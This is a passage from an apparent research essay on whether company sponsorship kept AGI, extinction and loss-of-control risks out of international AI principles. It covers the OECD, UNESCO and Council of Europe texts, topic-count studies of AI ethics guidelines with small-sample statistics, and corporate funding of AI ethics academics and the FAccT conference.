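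The Recommendation that UNESCO (2021) adopted in November treats control mainly as something people might choose to give up, rather than something they might lose without choosing to. Under the Recommendation, people may choose to rely on an AI system in limited contexts, but they keep the final responsibility and, as a rule, should not leave life-and-death decisions to it. The text does not appear to discuss AGI or human extinction, and it uses the word "existential" to describe humanity's need for a healthy environment.

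UNESCO's members also agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The EU's experts, by contrast, had dropped the term "red lines" after industry members reportedly threatened to leave. States negotiating without company members were thus willing to reject some current uses outright, but they still left out catastrophic risks. We would expect this if companies cared much more about product bans than about distant risks. The comparison is imperfect because UNESCO's Recommendation is not binding and governments could agree to it without changing much at home.

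### Three other bodies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and had 47 member states at the time. In 2019 it set up a committee to study whether AI needed a new treaty. Government representatives made the decisions, and companies and civil society groups could attend as observers. A successor committee negotiated the treaty, which the organisation adopted in May 2024. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and governments that join must consider whether any uses of AI need a moratorium or ban on those grounds. It does not mention AGI or human extinction, although many of the same governments had discussed losing control of AI at Bletchley six months earlier. The committee's mandate explains this omission better than company access does.

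Canada and France founded the Global Partnership on AI, which started work in June 2020 with 15 members. Public money from the two countries paid for expert centres in Montreal and Paris. Experts from universities, companies and civil society joined working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. No group focused specifically on catastrophic risk. Yoshua Bengio, who later became one of the best-known scientists warning about it, co-chaired the group on responsible AI. He was well placed to raise the subject, so it probably received little attention there partly because of what he and other experts considered urgent in 2020.

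The World Economic Forum had the closest ties to business, since its corporate members fund it. In 2019 it launched a Global AI Council co-chaired by Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee. The Forum concentrated on practical guidance, such as a framework for facial recognition that it wrote with France. The OECD lists that framework among measures to protect human rights. The Forum also involved people who worried about advanced AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI, had been vice-chair of an earlier Forum council on AI and robotics. The councils gave advice but did not negotiate a common declaration like the OECD and UNESCO texts.

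### Comparing the texts

| Body | Main funders | Company seats | Drafting method | Wording on AGI, catastrophe or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, Principles of 2019 | Member governments | 8 of 55 experts, or 9 with OpenAI | Experts set the scope; governments wrote and adopted the text | None by name; a general clause on safety |
| UNESCO, Recommendation of 2021 | Member states, with extra money from three governments and a Saudi foundation | None with a vote | Experts wrote a draft; states amended it by consensus | Apparently none by name; people keep final responsibility |
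| Council of Europe, treaty of 2024 | Member states | Observers only | States negotiated | None by name; possible bans on human rights grounds |
| Global Partnership on AI, founded 2020 | Mainly Canada and France | Some experts in working groups | Governments agreed a founding statement; experts wrote reports | None in the founding statement |
| World Economic Forum, AI council of 2019 | Member companies | Co-chair from Microsoft, among others | Advice and practical guides | No common declaration |

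Sponsorship alone does not explain the omission. States negotiated the UNESCO text line by line, without company votes and apparently without company money for the meetings, and they left out the same risks as the OECD. The OECD text is also hard to attribute to company members, who held about a sixth of the seats at a stage before the final wording was written.

The five rows are not independent tests, however, because the same people worked for several of these bodies. Moez Chakchouk, a senior UNESCO official, sat on the OECD's expert group, as did two officials of the European Commission, which was running the EU's expert group at the same time. The OECD and seven other intergovernmental organisations later formed a coalition to keep their work on AI compatible.

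The international bodies also borrowed from each other. The G20 took its principles from the OECD, and the Council of Europe used the OECD's definition of an AI system in its treaty. UNESCO's experts started work after the OECD principles and the EU guidelines were published. A drafter who began with either text would have had a long list of topics that did not include extinction. If companies had influenced the OECD in 2019, states could have repeated the omission in later texts without being lobbied themselves.

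Companies can also influence governments at home, well before delegations meet in Paris or Strasbourg. Governments also had their own commercial reasons to prefer mild language. In the preamble to the principles, the OECD's members wrote of making trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace" and preserving economic incentives to innovate. Officials who shared these aims might have avoided frightening subjects without any prompting from industry.

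Comparing adopted texts also cannot show whether somebody proposed a passage on catastrophe that was rejected. For the EU guidelines, the published draft and the members' accounts show how section 5.5 became a footnote. The best evidence that states kept such passages out would be a similar one in UNESCO's 2020 drafts that delegates then removed. For companies, it would be a record of the business members' comments on the OECD's draft, especially if any concerned termination.

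### The clause the OECD added in 2024

The OECD's 2019 principles had no provision for stopping an AI system. The OECD added one when it revised the principles on 3 May 2024. Principle 1.4(b) of the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that would let people safely override, repair or retire an AI system if it might do undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, counts this as one of three new provisions, with the other two covering misinformation and the integrity of information.

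The OECD had proposed the clause in its report to ministers the month before, in light of discussions on the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems". It described this as a key topic at the Bletchley summit and at the summits then planned in South Korea and France.

It is less clear who thought of the clause. The Digital Policy Committee formally proposed the revisions through its Working Party on AI Governance, which represents governments, but the OECD's history of the revision does not name a country, company or person behind the clause. The clause resembles the termination rule that Rotenberg had promoted in 2018 but is weaker. That rule would have required an institution to shut down a system it could not control, whereas the OECD clause only calls for the means to shut one down, where appropriate.

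Loss of control does not seem to have been governments' greatest worry when they asked for the clause. The OECD sent a questionnaire to the working party's delegates in December 2023, and most respondents named disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks of advanced AI. The evidence is thin because only seven respondents answered the question, and they had to choose five risks from a list the OECD had prepared.

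Another possible source of the clause is the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, although the report to ministers does not credit the group with it. The group first met in July 2023, with Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and a German official as co-chairs. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) described a broad consensus among experts that the possibility of AGI "should be planned for". The OECD's list of participants (2023) includes people from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta, Intel and Sony. It also includes several people who had worked on existential risk for years, among them Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, as well as Virginia Dignum, who had reportedly threatened to leave the EU group over its long-term section.

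Companies therefore still had seats at the OECD when it took up AGI and loss of control. This counts against the idea that they had to lose access before governments could discuss the subject. But companies may have changed their own position by then, which would also fit the explanation that they influenced the agenda.

The experts also disagreed. At a meeting of the futures group on 25 June 2024, more than seven weeks after ministers adopted the clause, several members wanted a separate line of work on AGI, including the risk that people might struggle to keep control of it. According to the OECD's summary (2024), others thought AGI already got too much attention, and one argued that large technology companies often drove the discussion to help them raise money.

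The OECD's public explanations of the revision were more cautious than its report to ministers. The OECD presented the new clause in its announcement as a response to "safety concerns". *Evolving with innovation*, a blog post on its AI policy site, describes the principles as addressing "tangible AI risks" such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The post does not mention that the OECD had cited the risk of humans losing control as a reason for one of the changes.

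## 2018–2022: counting topics in statements of AI principles

Five international bodies are too few for a proper comparison, and they borrowed from each other. But by 2018, companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations had published dozens of statements of AI principles. Researchers began to collect these statements and count the topics in them, and some compared companies' statements with the rest. If companies wanted to keep catastrophic risk off the agenda, it should appear less often in their statements than in the others.

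These counts are the closest thing to a statistical test for the years before 2023. They classify each text by the organisation that published it, so they do not measure sponsorship directly. A statement from a university centre with a corporate donor counts as a university text. Hagendorff's study, described below, counts the EU guidelines as a government text, although companies held about half the seats in the group that wrote them.

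### How researchers count topics

The method is called content analysis. Researchers choose a set of texts, define a list of topics, record which topics each text covers (known as coding), and compare groups of texts. A different choice at any step can change the result.

The results of a topic count depend on the choice of texts. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) describes a collection of 110 documents on AI ethics that the accounting firm PwC compiled. Only 59 of them contained a set of principles, and many of the others were reviews or recommendations. A researcher who counts only short lists of principles will leave out long reports, which have more room to discuss an unlikely disaster.

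Researchers also look for topics in different ways. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, used a keyword search. They collected 27 proposals and chose ten topics, one of which was AGI and superintelligence. The starting keywords for that topic were "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". They then used a language model trained on news articles to find words with similar meanings, and cut off each list at the first word that clearly meant something else. They counted a proposal as covering a topic if any word on that topic's list appeared in it even once.

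Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, gathered 84 documents and tagged every relevant passage without starting from a list of topics. This produced 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. They then grouped these into 11 broad principles, such as transparency, privacy and solidarity.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, read 21 major guidelines and recorded which of 22 issues each one covered. An issue counted only if the text discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, unless the text was so short that it consisted entirely of brief mentions.

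Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) conducted the largest study, *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*. They selected 112 of 224 documents and scored each one on 25 topics, including "AGI and existential threats". A topic scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was mentioned in passing and 2 if it was discussed substantively. Two people scored every document separately, then spent more than 40 hours in total resolving their disagreements.

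| Study | Texts | Method | Result on AGI or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27, up to 2018 | Keyword search for ten topics | Most texts do not cover it |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84, up to April 2019 | Free tagging, grouped into 11 principles | No category of its own |
| Hagendorff | 21, up to 2019 | One author, 22 issues | Reported as absent from all 21 |
| Schiff and colleagues | 112, January 2016 to July 2019 | Two readers per text, 25 topics | Among the least covered topics |

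The four samples overlap, so their similar results are not independent evidence of agreement. The Asilomar principles, the OpenAI Charter, the Partnership on AI's tenets and DeepMind's principles all appear in at least three of the four samples. Schiff and colleagues also used the lists from Jobin's team and PwC to check that they had not missed anything.

### Was the risk really absent?

Hagendorff made the strongest claim. He wrote that the most striking omission was that none of the guidelines discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats", but at least one guideline in his sample did.

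The Asilomar principles and the 2016 White House report are clear counterexamples. The principles explicitly call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. Hagendorff counted only 646 words in them, so his exception for short texts should have applied. The White House report has about a page on superintelligence and the possibility of extinction.

Other texts in the sample discuss AGI, though not necessarily extinction. The OpenAI Charter is about AGI from its first sentence, and warns of a race to build it without time for adequate safety precautions. The 2016 version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the engineers' association IEEE, has a section on the safety of AGI and superintelligence. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 encourage research on the potential risks of both. Researchers who worry about loss of control mostly do not expect AGI to be malevolent, so a text on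 making AGI safe can address their concern even if Hagendorff might not count it as a text about a "malevolent" AGI.

The error probably comes from the way he recorded omissions. His table has no row for AGI or existential risk, so he does not show a text-by-text check for it as he does for privacy or fairness. He also had no second reader who might have objected. *Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022) reviews this literature and describes him as arguing that existential threats were "underemphasized", which is weaker and more accurate than what he actually claimed.

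The finding by Zeng's team that most proposals do not cover AGI is safer, but a keyword search can miss a passage that describes the problem in other words. The team's sample included the Universal Guidelines for AI, whose termination rule is about loss of control but applies whether or not the system is an AGI. The team listed "human control" and "under control" as keywords for safety, so their method would tend to count such a rule under safety.

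Zeng and colleagues quote IBM's 2017 principles as predicting that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". The company raised a subject close to AGI in order to dismiss it. A search for "superintelligence" would miss that sentence, and a search that found it could not distinguish a dismissal from a warning. A search for self-improvement could also find unrelated statements. The Asilomar principles call for strict control of self-improving AI, while Japan's AI society asks its own members to pursue self-improvement.

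The lack of a category for existential risk in the study by Jobin and colleagues is even weaker evidence of what the texts contained. They were counting ethical principles, and extinction is an outcome that a principle might help to prevent. A passage on existential risk would most naturally have been counted under "non-maleficence", the principle of avoiding harm, which appeared in 60 of the 84 documents. Such a passage would have been easy to miss among so many. The study does show that harm in these documents mostly meant discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury.

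Schiff and colleagues provide the best evidence because they looked specifically for AGI and existential threats and counted passing mentions. These were among the six topics that received the least attention, along with cultural sensitivity, psychological effects and misinformation. Most of the documents that discussed AGI and existential threats argued that the concerns were uncertain or unrealistic and should not be a current priority. Schiff and colleagues cite two examples, the White House report and a paper from Austria's council on robotics and AI. Some official bodies therefore knew of the risk and openly gave it a low priority.

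### Why the texts were so quiet

Hagendorff's own suggested explanation was that most guidelines came from people with a background in computer science, and that "real" experts generally found the idea of strong AI rather absurd. He wrote that fear of it came more often from people without technical experience in AI, such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

Hagendorff's evidence for this was thin, a single page by the law professor Ryan Calo. In the same passage he also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose respondents hardly treated the idea as absurd. Expert opinion may still explain the omission, but Hagendorff did not measure it.

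Hagendorff also reported that "not a single guideline" raised industry-funded AI research. If so, the guidelines omitted sponsorship as well as catastrophe. Companies and the university researchers who depended on their money would have an obvious reason to prefer this. But Hagendorff's other claim that a topic was entirely absent was wrong, so this one needs checking.

The texts also served different purposes. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020), in *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, list six possible motives for publishing such documents, including a genuine wish to do good, gaining a competitive advantage, heading off stricter laws and appearing responsible. They warn that it is hard to tell which motives are behind a particular text. A company that wants to reassure customers would have little reason to mention human extinction. Omitting it from the company's own text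 would be ordinary marketing, and would not show that the company had kept the subject out of anyone else's.

### Companies compared with everyone else

Schiff and colleagues sampled 54 documents from governments and intergovernmental bodies, 26 from the private sector and 32 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), among which they counted universities and professional associations. Their sample allows a more direct comparison than the earlier studies do.

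Company documents covered an average of 12 of the 25 topics, compared with 15.5 for NGOs and 16.6 for the public sector. But Schiff and colleagues, summarizing the study, describe a consensus across sectors about what to neglect, and give existential risk as an example. If companies had been the main obstacle, NGO and government documents should have covered existential risk prominently, and they did not.

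One result, however, does fit what company influence would predict. NGOs paid more attention than companies to "misuse and hostile use", which is the other main route to an AI catastrophe and one where the companies' own products could be the weapon. But the category presumably also includes ordinary crimes such as fraud, so it is a poor measure of concern about mass death.

Government documents emphasized economic growth and unemployment far more than the others did. Schiff and colleagues concluded that the public sector followed an economic logic, usually more openly than companies did. The commercial aims in the preamble to the OECD principles fit this pattern.

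Company documents were also much shorter, averaging 14 pages, compared with 39 for the public sector and 46 for NGOs. Hagendorff's sample has a wider range, from Microsoft's principles at 75 words to the 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* at more than 108,000. A 75-word list is too short to explain why a machine might resist being switched off. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for some of their results, but point out that publishing something short is also a choice.

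The 2021 paper charts an average score for each topic and sector, rather than the percentage of each group's documents that raised existential risk. These averages combine how many documents raised a topic with how much they wrote about it. An average of 0.2 could mean that 20% of documents mentioned the topic in passing, or that 10% discussed it properly and the rest ignored it. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues have made their document-level data available in *AI Ethics Global Document Collection*, so another researcher could calculate the percentages.

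Zeng and colleagues also compared three groups of proposals: 13 from academia and non-profits, four from governments and ten from industry. They found that companies wrote more about collaboration and less about security and privacy. They don't mention a difference in how much the groups wrote about AGI, but with only four government texts, their comparison could have missed even a large one.

### Which texts count as industry?

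A comparison between companies and others is only as reliable as the classification of each organisation, and the researchers disagreed about how to classify some of the best-known ones.

| Publisher | Zeng and colleagues | Hagendorff | Schiff and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Academia and non-profits | Industry | NGO |
| IEEE | Academia and non-profits | Industry | NGO |
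| Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) | Academia and non-profits | Industry | Not given as an example |
| OpenAI | Industry | Non-profit | Not given as an example |

Each decision has some justification. Companies founded the Partnership on AI and provided most of its funding, but it is a non-profit with civil society groups among its members. ITI represents companies as a trade association but sells nothing itself. IEEE is a professional association for engineers, many of whom work for companies. Zeng and colleagues classed OpenAI as industry, although they noted that it called itself "a non-profit AI research company".

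These decisions can change the findings considerably. Hagendorff reported that industry texts covered an average of 9.1 issues and scientific texts 10.5. But two of his eight industry texts are editions of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which cover 14 and 18 issues, more than any other text in that group.

Sorting the texts as Zeng's team did, while keeping Hagendorff's issue count for each, widens the gap between the industry and scientific groups to 5.5 issues, almost four times its previous size. The industry group then consists of Microsoft, DeepMind, Google and IBM, with six issues each, and OpenAI, with four, so its average falls to 5.6. The scientific group gains the two IEEE texts, ITI and the Partnership on AI, and its average rises to 11.1.

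The problem is worse for catastrophic risk because so few texts mention it. The OpenAI Charter and IEEE's 2016 document both discuss AGI. Zeng's team classifies OpenAI as industry and Hagendorff classifies IEEE as industry, so either classification would provide evidence that industry was willing to write about AGI. A researcher who treated both organisations as non-profits would lose both examples and could easily conclude that companies avoided the subject.

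Jobin and colleagues used finer categories than the others, with separate ones for companies and for alliances of companies. Even so, they found four documents that belonged to more than one category and another four that they could not classify. These eight documents made up almost a tenth of their sample.

Schiff and colleagues assigned documents with several authors to the sector of the first organisation listed. To test their main results, they moved a small number of organisations to other sectors, and the results did not change meaningfully. This test is more reassuring about averages, such as the number of topics covered, than about a topic that only a handful of documents discuss, where moving one organisation could remove much of a group's total.

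### How many texts would be enough?

Better coding and classification would not solve the problem of small samples. Hagendorff's study had eight industry texts and 13 others. In a hypothetical example with these group sizes and invented counts, none of the industry texts mentions existential risk and five of the others do.

Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between industry texts (0%) and non-industry texts (38%) about 6.3% of the time, so the difference is not clear evidence that companies avoided the subject. This figure comes from Fisher's exact test, which statisticians use for small samples. The test assumes that the five mentions fell on the 21 texts at random, regardless of who wrote them. There are 20,349 ways to choose five texts out of 21, and in 1,287 of these all five are among the 13 non-industry texts.

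The usual, two-sided version of the test also includes results in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely. Here, those are the cases in which four or all five mentions land on industry texts, and they add another 4.7%. The total gives a *p*-value of about 0.11:

*p* = (1,287 + 910 + 56) / 20,349 ≈ 0.11

Researchers commonly call a difference statistically significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.05. This difference would not meet that threshold, even though none of the company texts mentioned the risk. The *p*-value measures how surprising the counts would be if the type of author made no difference, not the probability that companies had no influence. A sample of this size has low statistical power, so it would often miss a real difference.

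The result would be much weaker if one of the eight industry texts also raised the risk, because the *p*-value would rise to about 0.34. This would happen under Hagendorff's classification if a coder counted IEEE's section on AGI as a discussion of existential risk.

More texts would help if the pattern stayed the same. If each group were twice as large, with the topic appearing in none of 16 industry texts and ten of 26 others, the *p*-value would be about 0.007. But even a sample as large as the 112 documents that Schiff and colleagues studied might not be enough for a rare topic. If none of the 26 private-sector documents raised existential risk and nine of the other 86 did, the *p*-value would again be about 0.11.

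The test also assumes that the texts are independent, but drafters often borrowed from earlier ones. If one text leaves out catastrophe and ten others copy it, a researcher counts eleven omissions that result from one decision. The documents therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent texts would.

A significant difference would not prove that company influence was the cause either. Companies wrote shorter documents, often for customers, and short documents have less room for unusual subjects. A fairer test would compare company and non-company texts of similar length, purpose and date, but that would leave even fewer texts.

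### After July 2019

The literature continued until 2022, but the texts in these four samples all date from July 2019 or earlier. The samples therefore cannot show whether statements of principles changed in the three years before ChatGPT made powerful AI familiar to the public.

Research on advanced AI continued to develop in those years. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews literature up to January 2023, with a focus on work published between 2017 and 2022. Its third problem is how to align a system's goals with human goals. The list comes from AI2050, a $125 million programme paid for by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. In this case, money from a technology fortune supported attention to a problem closely connected with loss of control. The review covers research rather than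 policy texts, so it does not show that the subject had become more common in statements of principles.

Schiff and colleagues wrote in a 2022 chapter that the study of neglected topics was relatively underdeveloped. Most researchers had been looking for agreement between the texts, which makes it easy to overlook rare topics.

The document-level data from their project would be a good starting point for a study of sponsorship. Researchers would need to add who funded each document, how many of its drafters worked for companies, and whether it warned about catastrophic risk or dismissed it. They would also need separate codes for AGI, extinction, loss of control and deliberate misuse, because a text can discuss one without the others.

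## 2019–2022: company money in AI ethics research and its conferences

The topic counts include a university's statement as an academic text, whoever paid for the research behind it. Several researchers examined that funding between 2019 and 2022 and found that technology companies funded many of the academics who studied AI's effects on society and helped pay for the conferences where they met. Governments took advice from the same academics, so companies could have influenced policy meetings without sponsoring them or sending anyone.

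However, a funding tie does not show that an expert dropped a subject. Showing that would require comparing what funded and unfunded experts wrote about, or finding a record of a funder asking for something.

### How many professors had company money

For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at four leading universities (Stanford, Berkeley, Toronto and MIT) for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. A professor counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

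| Professors | Company funding | No company funding | Unknown | Share funded, leaving out unknowns | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The low end of the possible range assumes that none of the professors whose funding is unknown had company money, and the high end assumes that all of them did. The 58% figure for AI ethics may be too high, because one listed company award was enough to count a professor as funded, while counting one as unfunded required a fairly complete CV. It may also be too low, because some professors may leave company awards off their CVs.

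Professors who worked on AI had company funding just as often as those who had written about its ethics. Companies may therefore have been funding AI research in general, including work by professors who happened to write about ethics too.

Abdalla and Abdalla also used a broader measure of financial ties, which included past jobs, internships and funding for graduate study. On that measure, 32 of the 33 ethics professors with known histories had a tie to a company. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had one too, as a former Google intern.

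They also found that 10 of 17 opinion pieces on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with company ties. They had searched for "machine learning" together with words such as "fairness", "bias" and "racist". None of their search terms concerned safety or extinction, so they could not detect whether authors with company ties avoided those subjects.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of academic research to the tobacco industry's. In the 1950s, tobacco companies set up a research council that spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people who controlled its funding, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. Litigation revealed this, but Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable documents for AI, so they do not claim that technology companies intended to influence academics. They argue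 that funding can influence academics even without that intent, because researchers adapt their proposals to what a funder is likely to support. They also write that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, which makes the analogy more persuasive than the evidence alone would be.

Their best example of a company shaping a meeting comes from a book by the journalist Rana Foroohar. Google sponsored and planned a conference to change how policymakers discussed competition law, and invited a token critic to make it look balanced. Unlike loss of control over AI, competition law was an immediate legal threat to Google's business.

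Universities that received company money also employed some of the best-known people working on catastrophic risk. Berkeley, one of the four universities in the study, is home to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Parviainen's *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* (2024) reports that Oxford received at least £17 million from Google in the 2010s, mostly for technical research. Oxford housed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute throughout that decade. Company funding did not keep research on catastrophic risk out of either university, though individual researchers may still have felt pressure.

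### Ochigame's account from inside MIT

Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, under its director Joichi Ito. Ito financed projects through a $27 million fund that the lab ran with a Harvard centre. Most of the money came from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, a 2019 article in The Intercept, Ochigame argued that companies promoted talk of ethics to avoid legal limits on their products.

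According to Ochigame, legislators can leave a controversial technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban it. Companies tend to support the first two options and oppose restrictions or bans. When several American cities banned facial recognition, for example, Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. Academic research on making such systems fairer helped companies in this situation because it suggested that the problem was fixable.

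The most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI. In late 2018 its staff drafted a statement for California's judicial authorities on software that scores defendants to help decide who stays in jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of the software, but the draft listed minimum requirements for using it responsibly. Ito complained privately that the Partnership would "water down" his group's objections. In the final version, the staff added that many experts thought nobody should be detained based on a score alone.

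This supports Access Now's later complaint that civil society had little power in the Partnership. It is weaker evidence of commercial motives because, as Ochigame notes, none of the Partnership's major companies sold this kind of software. The article gives one participant's view, though it quotes emails and doesn't rely on memory alone. Neither Ito nor Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, responded to requests for comment. Omidyar funds The Intercept, which published the article, and also helped pay for the project the article attacks.

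Another of Ochigame's examples shows how a company can promote one subject without suppressing another. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork was the lead author of a 2012 Microsoft paper that arguably started the field of algorithmic fairness. She told Ochigame that she had long cared about discriminatory advertising, and that Microsoft managers encouraged the work because they were developing a new advertising system and wanted to avoid trouble with regulators.

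If companies helped fairness research grow this way, organisers of policy meetings would have found many experts on bias and few on loss of control. Company money could then have contributed to the gap even though nobody objected to loss of control as a subject. Ochigame does not make this argument, and none of these studies tests it.

### FAccT and its sponsors

Ito's fund also helped create the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the leading academic conference on the social effects of algorithms. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that companies had captured the conference. Six of its 11 sponsors in 2021 were companies, counting OpenAI, and the rest were mostly foundations. Company employees sat on its committees, while few organisers came from civil rights or activist groups.

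Their main example is a paper that FAccT accepted in 2021. Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants, set the scope of an audit of its product and paid researchers at Northeastern University to carry it out. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics. The researchers tested the software against the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines. Under this rule, if 50% of the most successful group pass the screening, at least 40% of every other group should pass.

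Pymetrics's software met the standard, and the company then advertised it as "independently audited". Young and colleagues object that the researchers accepted the company's definition of fairness and did not consider whether employers should use such software at all. The researchers had disclosed the audit's funding and the limits on its scope. The case shows a funder narrowing a research question, but not sponsors choosing the conference's topics.

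FAccT also published work that its sponsors disliked, including the paper by Young and colleagues. In 2021, when Google's sister company DeepMind was a sponsor, the conference published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models. Young and colleagues write that Google had tried to censor the critique, and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote it, lost her job at Google in the dispute. Google's pressure targeted criticism of technology it was already developing and using, and did not keep the paper out of the conference.

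FAccT's sponsors in 2021 included two AGI developers, DeepMind and OpenAI. If sponsors had been choosing the fairness conference's subjects, one might have expected these two to add AGI rather than keep it out.

In *The steep cost of capture*, Whittaker (2021) pointed out that academics depend on companies for more than grants and sponsorship, because modern AI research needs computing power and data that a few companies control. A conference can turn down a company's money more easily than researchers who need its servers or data can do without them. This dependence is a good reason to expect pressure on academics, but it does not show which topics they avoided. It probably mattered less for early work on loss of control, much of which was theoretical and needed neither large computers nor company data.

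### What the critics said was missing

These critics were looking for subjects that companies had pushed aside, and they had little reason to protect the companies. Ochigame wanted enforceable restrictions on surveillance, policing and military uses of AI. Abdalla and Abdalla wanted research on AI's social effects to be financially independent of the companies, and complained that researchers had reduced fairness to a mathematical problem. Young and colleagues wanted FAccT to give much more room to activists and to people whom algorithms had harmed.

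None of the three works lists loss of control or human extinction among the neglected subjects. Ochigame mentions machines "beyond the scope of human agency", but in a passage about responsibility for automated military targeting. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) includes an anonymous survey of 60 people involved in the conference, one of whom wrote that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research". The surrounding comments are about companies co-opting work on algorithmic harm, though the respondent could have had catastrophic risk in mind.

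In November 2020, the Future of Life Institute, which had more reason than most to suspect that companies were hiding catastrophic risk, interviewed Mohamed Abdalla about the study for a podcast. *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020) lists ethics washing, the avoidance of regulation and influence on policymakers among its topics, but not the suppression of work on extinction.

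A likely reason the critics didn't discuss this risk is that their priority was protecting people whom AI was already harming, through binding law. Their silence is therefore weak evidence about what companies did, but it shows that researchers could oppose company influence and still leave out the same risk.

### Sponsorship rules and refused sponsors

Some academics tried to limit company influence by objecting to particular sponsors. In 2018 a group withdrew from the Amsterdam Privacy Conference because one of its sponsors was Palantir, a data company that worked for US immigration enforcement. They started a campaign to get conferences to adopt criteria for accepting sponsors.

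FAccT went further than most conferences in limiting sponsors' influence. Its organisers admit in the *Sponsorship Policy* that outside money raises concerns about independence. Sponsors pay into a general fund, cannot decide how the conference spends their money, and have no say over papers or speakers. The steering committee can vote to refuse a sponsor. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adapted these rules for its own conferences.

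In 2022 FAccT's committee voted to refuse Google and Meta but accept $75,000 from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, warn that such votes may exclude only companies recently in the news. Companies still provided $260,000 of the $365,000 in sponsorship in 2022, or 71%. Registration fees alone would have fallen almost $200,000 short of the conference's essential costs.

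The largest sponsors got little that could affect the agenda. According to Parviainen, a sponsor that paid $75,000 in 2023 received a spoken acknowledgement and a logo at the venue. Barocas and Hildebrandt also list free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agreed to share them, which would help with recruitment.

Companies could also influence the conference through their employees, which refusing sponsorship would not have prevented. Microsoft gave only $5,000 in 2022, or 1.4% of the sponsorship, but Barocas and Hildebrandt counted seven Microsoft employees among the 72 members of the steering committee. One was Barocas himself, and the review acknowledges his conflict of interest. Microsoft (2022) also listed 17 accepted papers and a keynote speaker. Barocas and Hildebrandt recommended allowing at most two committee members from any one organisation, limiting each sponsor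 to 20% of total sponsorship and publishing the budget.

There is no sign that refusing money from Google and Meta changed the topics FAccT covered. In a press release the following year, ACM (2023), the computing society behind the conference, quoted one of FAccT's chairs, Sarah Fox, on the threats that new computational tools pose to human rights, democracy, equality and inclusion. These were the same kinds of concerns as before, although the press release does not show whether any individual papers covered loss of control.

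### Events that left companies out

A clearer comparison is a May 2023 workshop sponsored by the MacArthur Foundation and the Computing Community Consortium, which had also co-hosted one of the White House workshops in 2016. Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues (2024) explain in the workshop report, *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society*, that the organisers invited nobody from industry or government so that people could speak freely. However, the list of participants includes one person from Google and one from a New York state senator's office. A grant from the US National Science Foundation also supported the work.

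About half of the 53 attendees were computing researchers, and the rest were advocates or members of communities that AI had harmed. They discussed the surveillance of immigrants, errors in software for disabled people, and the automation of welfare. They complained that companies' perspectives dominated technology research, so that people asked how to improve a product before asking whether it should exist. They also wanted developers to show, as far as possible, that a system was safe before releasing it. That rule could apply to an AI system that people might lose control of, but the report does not discuss this possibility.

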